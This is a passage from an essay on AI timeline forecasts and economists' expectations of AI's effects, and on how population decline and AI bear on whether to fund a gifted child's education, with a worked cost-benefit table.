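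Early forecasts of AI disagreed by decades. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, recalls that the novelist Vernor Vinge expected a Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, between 2005 and 2030. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans in one survey gave even odds by 2026, while the median AI expert in a 2018 survey said 2061. If Hassabis is right, the public's estimate was off by two or three years and the experts' by more than thirty.

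Expert surveys are also sensitive to wording, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, they said 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey from the year before, so neither date is a firm basis for planning.

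Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd rather than the researchers forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it scored 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most.

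AI company leaders have been slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Applying this rule to Hassabis's forecast would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, and by the end of that range the child born in 2026 would be nine. The rule comes from short-range forecasts in a period of unusually fast progress, so it may not hold for AGI, which is a much harder goal.

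AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one came true on time. But it selects the most publicized predictions, and one that misses its deadline may be either premature or more fundamentally wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was too early in predicting that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI is about to transform everything, now writes that many companies have basically reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed more completely.

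Forecasters of both population and AI have predicted trends better than their consequences. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now. This record is a reason to take the early dates for capable machines seriously, but to doubt that human work will lose its value on the same dates.

### What economists expect

The fullest survey of economic effects is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots do almost all household and factory work faster than people. They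 gave a 47 percent chance to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can finish programming tasks that take a person five days and can run partly autonomous laboratories.

The AI experts put the combined probability of these two scenarios at 62 percent, and the economists put it at 61 percent. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private forecasts for the medium run. Some economists thought that an ageing population and lower immigration would offset part of AI's contribution. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity.

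Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5 percent a year, although the range for 2050 was 1 to 7 percent. If these economists are right, AI will not transform the whole economy quickly, but it could still replace researchers, who are a tiny part of the workforce.

Part of the moderate scenario already looks too cautious. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues found continues, the time horizons of the best public models would pass 40 hours, a five-day working week, in early 2027. The models would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and capable household robots may be much further off. The 14 percent for the rapid scenario is also a poor estimate of the odds that AI replaces theoretical physicists, because that scenario includes robots that can clean a house, which replacing physicists would not require.

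People who work on AI are far more confident than the public that it will make discoveries. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff see new systems earlier than other people, but many joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they gain if others share that belief.

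### Whether AI removes the case for people

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one. In an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis, Spears said that if AI makes people more productive, "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people". If AI lets a scientist make two discoveries a year instead of one, having one fewer scientist means losing twice as many discoveries. In Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears accepts that AI could substitute for people instead, but says nobody should be sure that it will.

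Spears's second argument is that customers depend on one another. A baker, for example, opens a shop only if enough people want pies. AI may supply ideas, but it will not necessarily add to demand for the things people want. This argument is strong for hospitals and bus routes, which cost a lot to run however few people use them. It is weaker for products whose fixed cost is mostly intellectual work, such as software. If AI halves the cost of designing a program while the number of customers also halves, the design cost per customer stays the same.

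Spears considers the value of good lives the most important reason to have more people. A world with fewer people contains less enjoyment, and advances in AI will not change that unless machines turn out to enjoy things in a way that matters morally. However, this argument does not show that the intellectual work of those additional people will be worth more.

On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson worries that population could fall before AI arrives. In that case, he expects innovation to slow almost to a halt as the economy shrinks. It would recover only when groups that have many children, such as the Amish, had grown large enough, which could take centuries. Spears is less hopeful about this recovery, because birth rates are falling among the Amish too and some of their children leave the community.

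The length of Hanson's pause depends on how much research is left to do. Suppose world population begins to shrink by 1 percent a year, and research shrinks in proportion. If AGI needs another 60 years of work at the original pace, it will take 92 years. If it needs 90, it will take 230, and if it needs 100 or more, it will never arrive. But if Hassabis is roughly right, AGI will come decades before the decline begins. Even the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers is before the earliest date forecast for the population peak. The pause is therefore a serious danger only if AI progress stalls for a long time.

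Noah Smith thinks humanity was already in trouble. In his December 2026 essay, he writes that Japan had four or five people of working age for every person over 65 in the 1990s, and only two by 2023. He presents AI as a gamble on a way out in his subtitle, "We had to roll the dice one more time". If the gamble succeeds, it will be partly because machines do the thinking that the missing people would have done. That would rescue living standards but remove much of the premium that Andreessen expects for the remaining workers.

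Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asks how a country could do well without such a rescue. In a *Washington Post* column of September 2026, he expected falling births and tighter immigration rules to shrink America's population soon, and proposed ways to keep that from becoming a disaster. His 2024 essay *The Age of Depopulation* in *Foreign Affairs* argued that living standards can keep rising if people are healthier, better educated and willing to work longer, and if economies stay open. This case for developing unused talent depends on skill rising faster than the population falls, which the projections allow for several decades, and does not depend on higher wages for talented people.

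### Too few workers and too few jobs

Baker was replying to Eberstadt's column when he argued that a country cannot run out of both workers and jobs.

A hypothetical country shows where this fails. It has 60 office workers and 40 manual workers, all employed. Its workforce falls by a fifth, to 48 office workers and 32 manual workers. Retired people still buy things, so the amount of work falls by only a tenth, to 54 office jobs and 36 manual jobs. AI then takes over a third of the office work, which leaves 36 office jobs. Twelve office workers are now unemployed, and employers cannot fill four manual jobs.

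The country has both problems at once. Baker is right about the total, since there are 80 workers and 72 jobs, and retraining four people would end the shortage. If AI took over a sixth of the office work, there would be 81 jobs for 80 workers, but three office workers would still be unemployed until they retrained. Japan already has a mild version of this problem, with many vacancies in construction and few in offices.

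In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest presumably comes from ageing.

Baker's two problems can also occur decades apart, which makes them harder to manage. A government that sees unemployed graduates in the 2030s may cut university places. If AI then proves less capable than expected, the country will lack experienced people in the 2050s, and raising and training replacements would take until the 2080s.

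### Whether to develop a talented child

Suppose a foundation can spend an extra $150,000 on summer courses, a better school and a university scholarship for a gifted ten-year-old. Suppose also that this raises the child's chance of becoming a researcher by 8 percentage points, which is half the gap between the shares of Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries who earn doctorates. All amounts below are discounted to 2026 at 3 percent a year.

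If AI stalls near its present level, research stays about as valuable as it is now. By the lower of the earlier estimates from Jones's equations, a researcher's work is worth about $190,000 a year more than it costs. At that rate, a forty-year career starting in 2044 is worth about $2.6 million in 2026, and an 8 percent chance of that value is worth roughly $200,000. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, but slower progress would not be a stall. People have declared a stall prematurely before. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote of a "wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and that similar reports appeared in late 2024.

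Under the example's assumptions, each researcher achieves twice as much if AI complements them, so the same chance is worth $400,000. Narayanan expects something like this in most intellectual jobs. He argues that machines can do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. If AI replaces researchers, a machine could have produced everything the child's research adds at no greater cost.

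Education also has benefits that do not depend on wages. Philip Oreopoulos and Kjell Salvanes (2011) reviewed evidence that schooling helps people to make better decisions about health, marriage and parenting, and to trust others more. Some of these benefits are disputed. Damon Clark and Heather Royer (2013) found that making British pupils stay longer at school did little for their health. Most of this evidence also concerns ordinary schooling, not programmes for gifted children. The example values all such benefits at $60,000, an invented figure, and counts them whatever AI does:

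expected net gain = $60,000 + (chance that AI complements × $400,000) + (chance that AI stalls × $200,000) − $150,000

| Replaces / complements / stalls | Net gain | Without the non-wage benefits | If the foundation can stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% / 40% | $150,000 | $90,000 | $162,000 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | $60,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | −$30,000 | −$90,000 | $18,000 |

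With the remaining odds split evenly, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of replacement is below 70 percent. Without the non-wage benefits, the limit would be 50 percent. With non-wage benefits worth $150,000, the spending would pay for itself even if replacement were certain.

The economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 would give a gain of $168,000, and Legg's 65 percent chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027 would still give $15,000. Neither percentage is the chance that machines will replace the researcher. This child's career would run from 2044 to 2084, so the chance of replacement at some point during it must be higher than the chance of replacement by 2030. Later replacement would reduce the gain by less, however. If it came ten years into the career, the researcher would already have produced about 37 percent of the career's discounted value.

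The date of the population peak hardly affects the decision. IHME's population projection for 2100 is about 14 percent lower than the UN's. If having fewer users made research 14 percent less valuable, the gain at a 50 percent chance of replacement would fall by about $21,000. Raising the chance of replacement from 20 to 80 percent lowers the gain by $180,000.

The last column of the table assumes that the foundation spends $50,000 before the child turns 16 in 2032, then decides whether to spend the other $100,000. If AI has replaced researchers by then, the foundation stops paying and the child keeps $20,000 of the non-wage benefits; otherwise it continues. The plan is now worthwhile until the chance of replacement reaches about 88 percent, because the foundation spends most of the money only if research still needs people. This favours paying for broad early education now and leaving expensive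 specialisation for later. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the outcome is still unclear in 2032, and a foundation that stops too soon may lose a researcher it would have needed.
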